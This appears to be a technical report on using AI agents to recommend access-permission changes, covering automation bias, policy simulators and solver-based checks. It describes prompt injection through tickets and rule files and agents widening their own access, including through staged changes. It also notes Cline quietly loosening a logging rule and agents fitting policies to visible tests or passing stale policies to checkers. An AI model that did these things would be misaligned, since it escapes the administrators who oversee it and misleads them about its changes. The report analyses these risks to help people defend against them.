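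Across all the easier rounds with advice from an AI, including those where the advice was good, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on its advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets 3.9%. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience of AI.

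The paper also reports that both groups rejected good advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed bad advice. That figure looks inflated because the analysis seems to count cadets as rejecting good advice when their first answer was already right and they kept it. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 easier rounds with advice for the whole group. The analysis includes 516, so it can't have left out the rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer.

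Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer that matched the AI's. In 29, the advice corrected a mistake. By this measure the advice caused slightly more errors than it corrected, although the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the AI's help.

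Half of the assessments had a ten-second countdown. The time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct answers more often, but when they did, their average error rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the changed answers may reflect ordinary inconsistency. Still, the 7% falls within the 6% to 11% range that Rosbach and colleagues cite from earlier medical studies.

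The rates have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable:

| Experiment | People | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers | Typing mistakes accepted | 18% |
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers | Mistakes accepted when spotting them took knowledge of the rules | 69% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Public | Switches to a wrong answer, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% |
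| Kahn and colleagues | Public | Switches to a wrong answer, out of such rounds with wrong advice (modelled) | 18.2% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets | Switches to a wrong answer, out of such rounds with wrong advice (modelled) | 8.3% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology experts | Correct answers abandoned for the AI's wrong one, out of all assessments with AI | About 7% |

### Which conditions resemble permission work

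*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias, or over-reliance on automated advice, and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks similar to their usual work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. Administrators are more like these experts than like the online workers, because they have expertise and are responsible for the results, so they should be less prone to automation bias.

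Permission work is harder to check, though. In the easier rounds of the aircraft test, everything a participant needed was on the screen, but an administrator checking a proposed grant has to work out how several layers of policy interact and what the job requires. The closest match is probably the annotation mistakes that workers needed to know the rules to notice. An administrator may notice a misspelt bucket name as easily as the workers noticed a typing mistake, but a rule that lets managers issue payments at midnight looks fine until somebody works through its conditions. Rejecting a suggestion can also mean writing a policy from scratch, while accepting it may take one click.

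Administrators also hear complaints about lost access but rarely about excess access, so an agent that often grants too much can appear to be doing well for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with tools that were consistently very accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. Administrators could therefore check a better agent's advice less carefully.

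How often administrators accept bad advice could have a significant effect. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 suggestions grant too much access. If administrators accept 18% of those, 18 over-grants reach the live system, compared with 69 if they accept 69%. If a new version of the agent makes only 50 bad suggestions, but administrators trust it more and accept 36% of them, the number of over-grants is still 18. Nobody has published the acceptance rate for bad permission advice, so an organisation would have to measure it among its own staff.

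### How good reasoning can produce bad advice

An agent can reason well and still give bad advice because its information is incomplete or out of date. It may not know the business reason for an unusual permission. For example, it might recommend disabling an auditor's account that nobody has used for eleven months, even though the auditor may need it next month. The auditor's manager would probably spot the mistake, but a central administrator who handles thousands of accounts might not.

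Stale data can lead an agent to recommend too much access or too little. Suppose an agent reads the staff directory on Monday and recommends extending a contractor's access. If the contractor leaves on Tuesday and an administrator approves the recommendation on Wednesday, someone who no longer works there will have access. The recommendation was correct when the agent made it, so the administrator needs to know when the agent collected its information.

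Someone may also corrupt the advice deliberately. Language models receive both their instructions and the documents they analyse as text, and they can't reliably distinguish between them. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a document the agent will read, such as a support ticket, the written justification on an access request, or a file in a software repository. This is called prompt injection. The attacker needs only the ability to submit text, because the administrator who approves the recommendation has the authority to change permissions. The administrator may have read only the agent's summary and not the text that influenced it.

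Some of the models that Groschupp and colleagues tested granted access because a request sounded plausible, so an attacker may not need a hidden instruction.

An agent's accuracy on ordinary requests doesn't measure how well it resists manipulation. Its ordinary mistakes may be scattered across many kinds of access, but an attacker wants a particular permission and can keep rewording the request until the agent recommends granting it.

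### Testing whether a task needs the access

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, tested a defence against planted instructions. It covers rule files, which developers keep in a repository to tell coding agents about a project's conventions and procedures. An attacker can add instructions to these files that lead an agent to request excessive access. Aletheia doesn't try to judge whether a file looks malicious. It runs the task to find out whether the work needs the access that the file requests:

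1. A language model reads the file and lists the permissions it asks for.
2. A coding agent does the task in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with all of those permissions. A set of tests then checks the finished code.
3. Aletheia restores the project to its original state, takes away one permission, and has the agent do the task again with the same file.
4. If the code passes the tests both times, Aletheia marks the missing permission as unnecessary and flags the file. It repeats the comparison for each permission on the list.

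Aletheia also checks that removing the permission reduced the agent's access. Permissions can overlap, so removing the right to read one file changes nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder.

In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but a rule file contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside server first. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the server. The agent can rename the function without connecting to the server, so Aletheia flags the rule file. In effect, Aletheia uses an experiment to estimate part of *N*, the access the work needs.

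Aletheia flagged all 314 attack files in the test and raised three false alarms among 85 benign ones (3.5%). Each file took about 44 seconds and cost 22 US cents on average. These are very good results, but every run used the same small renaming task in Python. Renaming a function needs hardly any access, so almost any access an attacker requests is unnecessary for the task. Deploying software to a server does need network access and credentials, so an attacker who misused only those might go undetected.

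False alarms could also become a burden where attacks are rare. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, a 3.5% false-alarm rate would produce about 35 false alarms for every real attack. Some would concern legitimate steps that the tested task didn't need. Shi and colleagues also warn that even if an agent can do without any one of several permissions, it may not be able to do without all of them. For example, an agent with two editing tools may need to keep one, even though it doesn't matter which.

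The method should suit permissions for software better than permissions for people, because a program can repeat a coding task with less access to test which permissions it needs, while an accountant can't repeat a month of work to test whether the payroll files were necessary. Aletheia's tests didn't cover tickets or written justifications, so its results can't show that an agent that reads such text is safe.

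### When the agent recommends access for itself

Suppose an agent that reviews storage permissions can't read the policy on one bucket, and it recommends giving itself a role that can read every policy in the account. The recommendation might be sensible, since models give worse advice when they have less information. But the agent would be both requesting the access and providing the evidence for it, which is a conflict of interest.

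An agent could recommend excessive permissions for itself even if it isn't seeking power. The frontier models in *FORTIS* often chose broader tools than a task required, though nobody seems to have tested whether agents do the same when they formally recommend their own permissions.

Shi and colleagues faced a similar problem. If a rule file could define what counts as finishing the task, it could make the upload part of the task, and Aletheia would accept the upload as necessary. They therefore require the tests and the agent's basic permissions to come from outside the file. The same principle works for an agent's own access. Before considering the agent's request, a person should write down what the agent's job requires, without relying on the agent's account of it.

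The agent sometimes recommends changes that would widen its own access without mentioning this. It might belong to a group that would gain a permission, or be able to take on a role that the change would broaden. A new bucket policy might open the bucket to every principal in the account, including the agent. To catch these cases, a reviewer has to compare what the agent can do before and after the change, whatever the change's stated purpose.

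Even that comparison can miss access that builds up over several steps. An agent might first recommend an Allow rule that an existing Deny rule overrides, and weeks later recommend deleting the Deny rule as obsolete. The first change gives the agent no new access on its own, and a reviewer who sees only the second may mistake it for routine cleanup. Together, the changes do give the agent new access, so the reviewer should compare its current permissions with the original written description of its job as well as with its permissions the day before.

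## Simulating a change before it takes effect

An administrator who can see what a change would do before making it can rely less on the agent's account of it. Policy simulation means computing what a proposed policy would allow or deny before it takes effect, and the large cloud providers all offer tools for this. The tools check the policy against test requests, which an administrator can list by hand or a program can take from old logs. Some systems can also try a new rule on live requests without enforcing it.

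### Testing a list of requests

AWS's policy simulator takes a principal or a draft policy, along with a list of actions and resources, and calculates whether AWS would allow each action on each resource. It never sends a real request, so an administrator can safely test whether a program could delete a bucket. The simulator also shows which policy allowed or explicitly denied a request, according to AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*.

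Take the program that writes a monthly summary and needs only to read the current files in the `reports` bucket. A few test requests would expose several mistakes in a policy that an agent drafts for it:

| Test request | Right answer | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Read a current file in `reports` | Allow | The rule names the bucket but not the files in it |
| Read a file in another bucket | Deny | The resource is a bare wildcard |
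| Delete a file in `reports` | Deny | The action is `s3:*` |
| Read an older version of a file in `reports` | Depends on the job | The agent guessed what the program needs |

On 30 July 2026, AWS extended the simulator so that it can leave out policies already in force, which shows what would happen if an administrator removed them. *I Tried Out "PolicyExclusionList," a New Feature of IAM Policy Simulator* (2026), from the Japanese IT company Classmethod, describes a test on a user with a policy that allowed reading files, a Deny rule that blocked it, and a permissions boundary that didn't include that permission. When the test left out only the Deny rule, the simulator still returned a denial because of the boundary. It returned "allowed" only when the test left out both the Deny rule and the boundary.

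An agent might recommend deleting such a Deny rule as redundant, and the simulation would seem to support this, since the deletion alone grants no new access. But the deletion would leave only the boundary blocking access, so an administrator considering several removals should simulate them together as well as one at a time.

The simulator can also give misleading results when its inputs are incomplete. It fetches policies attached to resources, such as buckets, only in the web console and only for four resource types. According to AWS's *How to simulate policies*, it can't include these policies when the principal is a role, which is how programs on AWS usually run. Simulating the removal of a permission can therefore return "denied" even though the bucket's policy would still allow access.

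A less obvious problem is that missing details can make a test pass for the wrong reason. Suppose a rule depends on the network address and the tester doesn't supply one. When called through AWS's programming interface, the simulator returns a denial and lists the missing value, so a test that expects a denial passes. Classmethod found that the bucket named in a test doesn't have to exist, so a misspelt bucket name can have the same effect.

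With Microsoft's What If tool, an omission has the opposite effect. The tool simulates one sign-in and lists the Conditional Access policies that would apply to it. Microsoft gives the example of a policy for high-risk sign-ins to Office 365 from the United States. If the tester specifies the user, the application and the country but not the risk, the current preview version reports that the policy doesn't apply. Since these policies mostly add requirements, the simulated sign-in looks easier than a risky one would be. The tool also ignores dependencies between services, so a simulated sign-in to Microsoft Teams leaves out any policy on Exchange Online, the email service that Teams relies on.

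### Replaying past requests

Google's cloud service avoids the need to think up test requests by taking them from its logs. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes four steps:

1. The simulator retrieves the access attempts that the logs recorded in the last 90 days.
2. It works out the result of each attempt under the current policies, including those that the resource inherits from the folder or organisation above it.
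3. It works out the results again under the proposed policy.
4. It lists the attempts whose results differ, mainly as access gained or access revoked.

The second step is needed even though the logs already show what happened, because an administrator may have changed other policies during those 90 days. Without this step, the list would mix the effects of any such changes with those of the new one.

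The simulator returns some results as unknown because it can't evaluate rules with conditions, and it can't check a group's membership if whoever runs it lacks permission to see the members. An agent with narrow read access will therefore get more unknown results than a security administrator would.

The replay may also cover much less than 90 days of work. Google Cloud says a simulation fails if the project or organisation has more than 5,000 log entries for the period, which is only about 55 a day. Its command-line reference, *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access*, gives a different limit, which is that the tool replays the most recent 1,000 entries. At 50 entries a day, that would be 20 days of history. The tool also supports few types of resources. It covers storage buckets but not the files in them, so a replay couldn't properly test a rule like the one for the summary program.

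Policies that deny access have a separate simulator, which reports only lost access. If an agent recommends loosening a deny policy, the change could therefore open a great deal of access without the simulator flagging it. Google Cloud also warns that the simulator's log period can end as many as 15 days before the simulation.

### A role unused for 90 days

Suppose an accounting program uses a role once a year, on 28 December, to close the company's books. On 1 October, an agent notices that the program hasn't used the role for 90 days and recommends removing it. A careful administrator runs a replay covering the period since early July. According to Google Cloud's *Test role changes with Policy Simulator*, the tool prints "No access changes found in the replay" when the old and new policies give the same results, as they do here. The administrator approves the change, and on 28 December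 the closing job fails.

The agent recommended removing the role because 90 days of logs showed no use of it. The simulator then replayed the same logs to look for requests that depended on the role, so it was almost certain to find none. A clean result confirms that the agent read the logs correctly but adds no evidence about whether the program needs the role.

Checking a recommendation against past use still has some value, because the recommendation can be wrong about that too. On 13 October 2025, Google Cloud warned in its *Policy Intelligence release notes* that its automated role recommendations might be out of date and inaccurate, and told customers to check usage before applying them. Google fixed the problem nine days later. Replaying up-to-date logs could have caught some of those errors.

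If a job runs one day a year, its role looks unused in a 90-day log for about 275 days of the year. The problem is worse with shorter windows, such as the 30 days of activity that AWS uses to recommend cuts to roles it created automatically. AWS's *Apply least-privilege permissions to a role created automatically* warns that a quarterly job's permission can appear unused. With a 30-day window, the permission would look unused about two-thirds of the time.

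Thirteen months of logs would have shown the December run. They still wouldn't show a need for emergency access that a principal is entitled to but hasn't used yet, because logs record only what it has done. The administrator could instead have asked the accounting team what the role was for, or run the closing job on a test system without the role. A simulator that tests listed requests would also have worked if somebody had put the closing job's requests on the list.

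### Why replay finds lost access more easily than excess access

Replaying logged requests against a new policy can reveal an under-grant only if the log includes a request that the work needs but the policy denies, and an over-grant only if it includes one that the policy allows but the work doesn't need. People and programs mostly request what their work needs, so a log contains many needed requests and very few unneeded ones.

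If a developer widens the summary program's access from reading files to `s3:*`, a replay of past requests will show no difference, because the program never tried to delete a bucket. The result would be the same whether the developer added one unneeded action or 105. Google Cloud likewise describes the simulator's purpose as making sure that principals don't lose access they need.

A replay shows that a change would grant new access when the log contains a denied attempt that the new rules would allow. Someone still has to judge whether the original denial was correct or a mistake that kept a person from working.

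### Trying a rule on live sign-ins

In Microsoft's report-only mode, administrators can see how many real sign-ins a Conditional Access policy would have blocked and how many would have required a further step, such as a second proof of identity. Because the system doesn't prompt users for that step, the log can't show whether they could have completed it. Microsoft warns that even in report-only mode, policies requiring an approved device can prompt users of Macs, iPhones and Android phones to choose a certificate.

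The same page recommends testing edits to a policy already in force by making a report-only copy with the proposed changes and comparing its results with the original's. This seems especially worthwhile when Microsoft's agent proposes merging two policies, since an administrator can apply the merger with one click.

Report-only mode has much the same limitation as replay, since it tests only the sign-ins that happen while it runs. The built-in impact view covers at most the past month.

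After that, the administrator can enforce the policy gradually. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes a process in which the administrator reviews the agent's five-phase plan, can move groups of users between phases, and decides when to start the next phase. The original policy stays in report-only mode for everyone, so it keeps collecting data on users whose phase hasn't started.

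If the new policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins in any phase, the rollout pauses automatically. This should catch a widespread lockout, but a small group could still lose all its access. Suppose 120 of the 2,000 sign-ins in a phase come from warehouse staff with an old email program. If the policy blocks only those 120, the rate is 6% and the rollout continues. The limit also doesn't protect against granting too much access, because a policy with too many exceptions blocks fewer sign-ins than it should.

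Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm that follows the company, concluded that no single Microsoft Conditional Access tool covers the whole process from designing a policy to fixing it after deployment, so customers have to combine several.

### Multiview: showing what each fix would open

The best evidence that people make safer changes when they can see the consequences comes from Multiview, the 2023 tool that Shen and colleagues built for administrators facing an access denial. It uses no language model. It works on a copy of the live system, so its experiments can't damage real data:

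1. It finds the cause by switching rules off and on. First it removes all the access checks from one component, such as the web server or the file system, and retries the blocked request. If the request still fails, it rules that component out. It then narrows the search to particular files or tables and to single rules.
2. It generates possible fixes. It can give the user a different role, allow the user more actions, or add a rule for the particular file or folder. If one fix allows everything that another does and more, Multiview discards the broader one. Each of the fixes that remain opens something that the others don't.
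3. It shows what each fix would change. It generates requests from the system's users, resources and actions, tests them before and after the fix, and lists every result that differs.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice, a student volunteer, needs to see this year's applications on an Apache web server, but only staff can open the folder. An administrator could add her to the staff group, but she could then see everything else that staff can. Giving her access to the whole applications folder would expose earlier years' applications. The narrowest fix is a new rule for this year's folder only, which takes a little more work to write.

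Multiview generates requests that nobody has ever sent, so it can reveal over-grants that a replay of old logs would miss. A university department's course website had 296,036 files and folders, which made 5.05 billion possible requests. To keep the number of tests manageable, Multiview tests only the users and resources that a fix could affect. For three possible fixes to one denial on that site, it needed 18,348 requests and took 28.8 seconds.

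Shen and colleagues tested the tool with 11 professionals and nine graduate students. Each participant worked on five realistic denials, two or three of them with Multiview's report and the rest without it, and could search the web throughout. A security expert judged whether each fix was safe. Ten people attempted each problem under each condition:

| Cause of the denial | Insecure fixes without the report (of 10) | Insecure fixes with it (of 10) |
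|---|---|---|
| User in the wrong group on the file system | 0 | 0 |
| Web server can't pass through a folder | 5 | 0 |
| User in the wrong group in the web server's settings | 7 | 1 |
| User's network address wrongly on a block list | 6 | 0 |
| Rules combined with the wrong logical operator | 4 | 0 |

Overall, insecure fixes fell from 22 in 50 (44%) without the report to one in 50 (2%) with it, and participants took 62% less time on average. The third problem resembled Alice's. Without the report, four people added the volunteer to the admission officers' group, which could also read financial records, and two let every student see the applications. The one insecure fix made with the report came from a participant who ignored the list of consequences and also added the volunteer to the officers' group.

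These results are striking for a small study, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from seeing the consequences, because the report also identified the cause and offered narrow fixes. In another trial by the same researchers, better log messages alone nearly eliminated insecure fixes, though some participants in this one copied unsafe commands from forums despite an accurate message. An experiment could separate the effects by telling all participants the cause and showing only half of them the consequences.

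Multiview's success also depends on how much of the system it covers. It found helpful fixes for 89 of 112 real failures from eight kinds of server software. Of the other 23, 13 involved components it didn't cover, mostly SELinux, an extra Linux security layer. Six involved add-on modules, and four were syntax errors. The researchers started with 186 real denials and left out 74 that they couldn't reproduce, so the success rate across everything an administrator might run into could well be lower.

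Multiview leaves the choice of fix to the administrator because it can't determine whether a volunteer should see last year's applications. An AI agent that recommends a single fix hides that choice unless it also presents the alternatives and what access each would grant. The agent could write the explanation, while a program like Multiview calculates the consequences.

### Who should choose the tests

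AI agents can now run some of these tools. PolicyLayer's *simulate_principal_policy* describes a connector that lets an agent run the AWS simulator on a list of actions the agent supplies. This helps catch slips, such as a rule that names a bucket instead of the files inside it. But an agent that has misunderstood the job will probably choose tests that contain the same misunderstanding.

If a rule lets finance managers issue payments only during business hours, an agent may wrongly believe that the exception for the office network also lifts that limit. It writes this mistake into the policy, then tests a midnight payment from the office, expecting the simulator to allow it. The simulator allows the payment, and the agent reports that every test passed. An agent that tests only payments at noon would also report that every test passed.

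People who know the work and the data should choose the main tests, preferably before they see the agent's proposal. A program's owner can list the requests that must succeed, including those the program makes only once a year, and the data's owner can list the requests that must fail. A security administrator can supply the conditions, such as times and network addresses, and add a test whenever a mistake gets through. The agent can suggest further tests, but it shouldn't be able to delete or replace the ones people wrote. If a result is unknown or a required value is missing, the test hasn't passed.

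It also makes sense to hide some of the tests from the agent. An agent that sees every test may write a policy that fits only those requests, as CodeLlama sometimes did in the tests by Hall and colleagues. Hidden tests would reveal some of these failures. No list can include every request, so some checkers use mathematical proof to cover all possible requests.

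## Automated checks that a change grants no more than it should

An automated least-privilege check is a program, not a language model, that tests whether a policy grants access beyond a stated limit or beyond observed use. Some compare the access a principal holds with the access it has used, or with what its source code appears to need. Others translate policies into logic and prove statements about every request the policies could allow, including ones nobody thought to test.

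### Comparing granted access with used access

AWS's tool for these checks is IAM Access Analyzer. IT Brew's *How AWS IAM stays busy behind the scenes* (2025) describes a feature that lists the permissions, roles and keys an organisation isn't using. Google Cloud also bases its role recommendations on past use, and suggests removing a role or replacing it with a narrower one when recent activity doesn't justify it.

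A list of unused permissions still leaves somebody to rewrite the policy. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, automated the rewriting at AWS. Their tool, IAM-PolicyRefiner, takes a policy and a log of the requests it allowed, and narrows the policy in three steps:

1. It matches each logged request to the first rule that allows it.
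2. For each part of a rule, such as the action or the resource, it finds the narrowest pattern that covers all the matched requests.
3. It deletes any rule that no request matched.

The new policy allows every logged request and nothing that the old policy denied. It also keeps the old policy's structure, so a person can compare the two line by line. The researchers rejected a policy that lists exactly the logged requests because it would be unreadable and would block any student who submitted a file with a new name.

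That student comes from the paper's example, in which an instructor gives teaching assistants broad access during a trial run of a course. The tool then narrows it:

| Purpose of the rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Any action beginning with `s3:Get`, anywhere in the course's bucket | `s3:GetObject`, in the autumn folder only |
| Uploading files | Any action beginning with `s3:Put`, anywhere in the bucket | `s3:PutObject`, in the autumn grades folder only |
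| Using encryption keys | Every action on any of the course's keys, from any network address | Encrypting and decrypting with one key, from addresses beginning with 10.226 |

D'Antoni et al. tested the tool on 11 real roles that colleagues had volunteered, using three months of logs from 2023. It took seconds per role and removed 76% of a role's allowed actions on average. The cut ranged from three of seven actions to 233 of 235. The share removed from all the roles combined was higher, about 95%, because the broadest roles lost the most.

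A policy fitted to a log may block work that the log doesn't contain. To test for this, the researchers gave the tool only the first part of each log and measured what share of the full log's requests the new policy allowed. With the first 5%, the policies for six of the 11 roles allowed every request, and with the first half, all 11 did. But with the first 10%, one role's policy allowed only 62% of requests. In such cases the early requests created resources and the later ones deleted them or moved their data, so an agent that tightens a new project's permissions in its first weeks could easily block the clean-up at the end. Like a replay of old logs, the test would also miss a job that runs once a year.

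A second version of the tool adds a Deny rule to block the unused actions that Access Analyzer finds. When first tried on six roles, it produced the same rule for each, denying every action on every resource. The unused actions belonged to different services and their names had nothing in common, so the only single pattern that covered them all was an asterisk. The researchers then let the rule list several actions separately, which cut the allowed actions by 57% on average.

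Usage data can also preserve old mistakes. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that the log contains no malicious requests and that a role needed everything it used. If the accountant who moved to marketing still opens the payroll files now and then, the tool keeps that access. It would also keep access that an intruder had used. Wu, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) built a similar tool, Restricter, which tightens each Allow rule against a log, and any tool of this kind depends on the log in the same way. Such tools are still worth using because they remove excess access that nobody uses but an intruder could.

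### Deriving a policy from source code

A new program has no log to show which permissions it uses, but a tool can estimate its needs from the code. PrivLess, the tool from the study of cloud programs on GitHub, did this, and AWS's IAM Policy Autopilot does something similar for AI coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. AWS (2025) released it as open source in November 2025. It scans a program for calls to AWS services and looks up the permissions that each call requires. This step doesn't use a model, so the same code always produces the same policy. In 2026 AWS added support for Java and, according to *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026), for policies that let a team set up the infrastructure itself.

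The resulting policy is a first draft and often grants too much access. AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot* says that the tool's policies "prioritize functionality over minimal permissions". In AWS's demonstration, a program uploads files to one bucket but reads the bucket's name from a setting at runtime. The tool can't predict the name, so its policy allows uploads to every bucket.

The coding assistant in the demonstration, Cline, then rewrote the policy. It improved the policy by limiting uploads to the right bucket and encryption permissions to one key. But it also expanded the rule for writing activity logs, which Autopilot had limited to one account in one region, to cover all accounts and regions. AWS doesn't mention this change in its post. The practical harm is probably slight, since another account would normally have to grant access too, but a rewrite that mostly tightens a policy can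 still loosen part of it. AWS does warn that the assistant may modify the policy and that a person should review the result.

### Asking whether any new request gets through

A constraint solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, would have found Cline's wider rule. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the formula is called unsatisfiable.

Take a policy on the `reports` bucket with two rules:

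- Rule 1 allows finance staff to read any file in the bucket if the request comes from the office network.
- Rule 2 denies everyone access to the payroll folder.

Somebody asks an agent to tidy the policy. The agent returns both rules with clearer names but leaves out the network condition. To compare the versions, a program writes each as a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows:

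- Old = (finance AND read AND in `reports` AND from the office) AND NOT (in payroll)
- New = (finance AND read AND in `reports`) AND NOT (in payroll)

The solver then looks for a request that satisfies *New AND NOT Old*, meaning one that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. A request that meets every condition in New can fail Old only on the office network condition, so the request must be from a member of the finance staff reading a file outside the payroll folder from outside the office network. The solver can return an example, such as an analyst reading `reports/june.csv` over a café's Wi-Fi.

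One example is enough to show that the change adds access. The reverse query, *Old AND NOT New*, is unsatisfiable because the new policy still allows everything the old one did, so the new policy is strictly more permissive. If the agent puts the condition back, both queries become unsatisfiable, which proves that the tidied policy allows exactly the same requests as the original. The proof covers every file name and network address, including files that don't exist yet. A simulation would have caught the mistake only if someone had listed a request from outside the office.

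Reading the text of a change is a poor substitute for an automated check, because two edits that look almost identical can have opposite effects. Deleting a condition from an Allow rule adds access, but deleting one from a Deny rule removes access, since the denial then applies in more situations.

### Zelkova and the checks built on it

AWS's system for such queries is Zelkova. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes how it translates the whole policy language, including wildcards, dates and network addresses, into formulas for several solvers that run at once. Some of these problems are extremely hard in theory, but in a sample of a million real ones, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. When the solvers run out of time or a policy contains something Zelkova can't translate, it returns "unknown".

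In one of the paper's examples, a small difference between two message queue policies is dangerous. Both appear to accept messages only from a single approved source, but one has the prefix `ForAllValues` on its condition. AWS treats a condition with that prefix as met when the request names no source, so anyone can send messages to that queue. Zelkova marks that policy as open to the world and the other as closed.

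Customers can run Zelkova through Access Analyzer. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes three checks:

- The new-access check compares a policy with a reference policy, often the version in force, and fails if the new one allows anything more.
- The specified-access check fails if the policy allows any action, or access to any resource, on a list of forbidden ones. AWS gives the example of a policy that fails because it would let its holder stop or delete the audit log.
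- The public-access check fails if a resource's policy could open it to the public.

All three checks can run before a policy takes effect, although Yeboah-Duako and Datta write that Access Analyzer identifies problems only after the access is in place. Their description is true of its unused-access findings. When a check can't reach a definite answer, it fails the policy. This causes some false alarms but makes a pass strong evidence.

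AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* gives less helpful feedback than it could. In the worked example, the solver produced a request that the agent could learn from. Backes and colleagues listed returning such a request to users as future work, but the tool's response format still has no field for one. The response gives PASS or FAIL, a description, and the rule responsible, naming one rule at a time if several are at fault. An agent that dropped the network condition would learn that Rule 1 allows new access, but it might have to work out that the network was the problem.

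### Counting how many requests a policy allows

A new-access check gives the same answer whether a change allows one extra request or a billion. A model counter can measure the size of the change, because it counts the solutions to a formula instead of looking for just one. Vatsa and colleagues call the number of requests a policy allows its permissiveness. Counting the solutions to *New AND NOT Old* measures the access a change adds, and counting those to *Old AND NOT New* measures the access it removes.

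Counting the requests a policy allows helps catch a wildcard that covers far more than its author meant, but, like counting excess permissions, it ignores how dangerous each item is. Suppose a policy lets 50 people perform three actions on each of 10,000 files, which makes 1.5 million possible requests. Letting the same people read another 10,000 files, all old press releases, would be harmless but add 500,000 requests, while letting them delete the bucket that holds the files would add only 50 and could destroy everything in it.

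The same problem affects PolicySummarizer, the tool that helped 41 students and engineers compare policies, because it uses counting to decide whether a model's summary is close enough to the exact result. In a larger test, Vatsa and colleagues report average similarities of 0.97 in one direction of comparison and 0.89 in the other. A summary could score 0.97 and still omit the 50 requests that delete the bucket, so a reviewer who relies on such a summary should also run an exact check for the most dangerous actions.

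Deciding whether a policy is public also involves counting. D'Antoni (2024) explains in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* that AWS looks for the trusted parties a policy names, such as accounts, networks and users, and calls the policy public if it grants access beyond a small set of them. Network addresses complicate this because one company's range can contain 65,536 of them. If each counted as a separate party, an ordinary rule for office staff would look like public access.

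### Proposing, checking and revising

These checks suit AI agents well because they are fast. AWS points out that a single agent can open dozens of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared set of files, in one afternoon. No administrator could compare that many policies by hand, but a solver can usually do each comparison in under a second. The process can work like this:

1. The agent proposes a policy as a pull request.
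2. An automated pipeline fetches the policy in force and the organisation's stated limits, then runs the checks.
3. If a check fails, the pipeline returns the rule at fault and, if the tool supplies one, a request that should not have got through.
4. The agent revises the policy and submits it again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
5. If the policy passes, it goes to a person for approval. If it never passes, the pipeline stops it.

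The last step differs from that of CloudFix, the repair system that Hall and colleagues tested. When CloudFix runs out of attempts, it returns the best policy it has found, even though that policy still gets some of the listed requests wrong. A partial repair is a useful result in research, but in a live system an administrator might not notice that the policy had failed.

The pipeline, not the agent, must choose which policies the check compares. AWS's new-access check takes both the old and the new policy from whoever calls it. Even without bad intent, an agent could supply an outdated copy of the old policy, or its own rejected draft in place of the old policy, and get a PASS for a change that adds a great deal of access. It makes sense to let the agent run the checks as often as it likes while drafting, as long as the run that decides approval happens in an environment the agent can't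 change.

For the same reason, the agent shouldn't be able to edit the stated limits, turn off the pipeline or approve its own exceptions. According to AWS, its Agent Toolkit includes conditions that distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, so an administrator can write a Deny rule that stops agents from changing the checker's settings but still lets people change them.

AWS is now applying the same methods to agents' own access. In December 2026 it announced Greenlight. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026) reports that Greenlight uses automated reasoning to examine access controls for AI agents. Nobody seems to have published results from it yet. Proving that an agent holds only suitable permissions would limit what it can do directly, but wouldn't show that its advice about other people's permissions is good.

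### When "no new access" is the wrong limit

If a new employee needs access to a folder, the correct change adds access, so a check that rejects any access the old policy didn't grant will fail it. A team that sees such failures every day will probably start approving the changes anyway, including ones that grant too much.

The usual remedy is to compare the proposal with a fixed ceiling instead of the old policy. AWS recommends writing the ceiling as a policy that allows everything and then denies whatever the organisation wants to forbid, so a proposal fails only if it allows something forbidden. Backes and colleagues describe a university that wants files in its computer science buckets to be readable only from its own network. Its ceiling allows reading from that network and every other action from anywhere, so the check tests only this requirement. It lets a professor give a new assistant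 access but rejects an agent's policy if the agent drops the network condition.

A ceiling this loose also lets through many over-grants. The university's ceiling would pass a policy that lets any member of the public delete the exam papers, because it restricts only reading. An organisation can use several ceilings, or run the strict comparison for changes meant as clean-ups and the looser one for new grants. A clean-up should not add access, so a failed check there nearly always deserves attention.

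A ceiling can't catch under-grants, so the rules that denied everything for six roles would have passed. The pipeline therefore also needs a floor. To check it, the solver looks for a request that satisfies *Floor AND NOT New*, meaning one that the work requires but the proposed policy denies.

### Access that depends on several policies

A proof also covers only the policies given to the solver, so AWS's custom checks can pass a dangerous change. Suppose an agent recommends removing an old Deny rule from a policy that contains only Deny rules. That policy allows nothing before or after the edit, so the comparison correctly finds no new access in it, even if the removal lets an Allow rule in another policy take effect.

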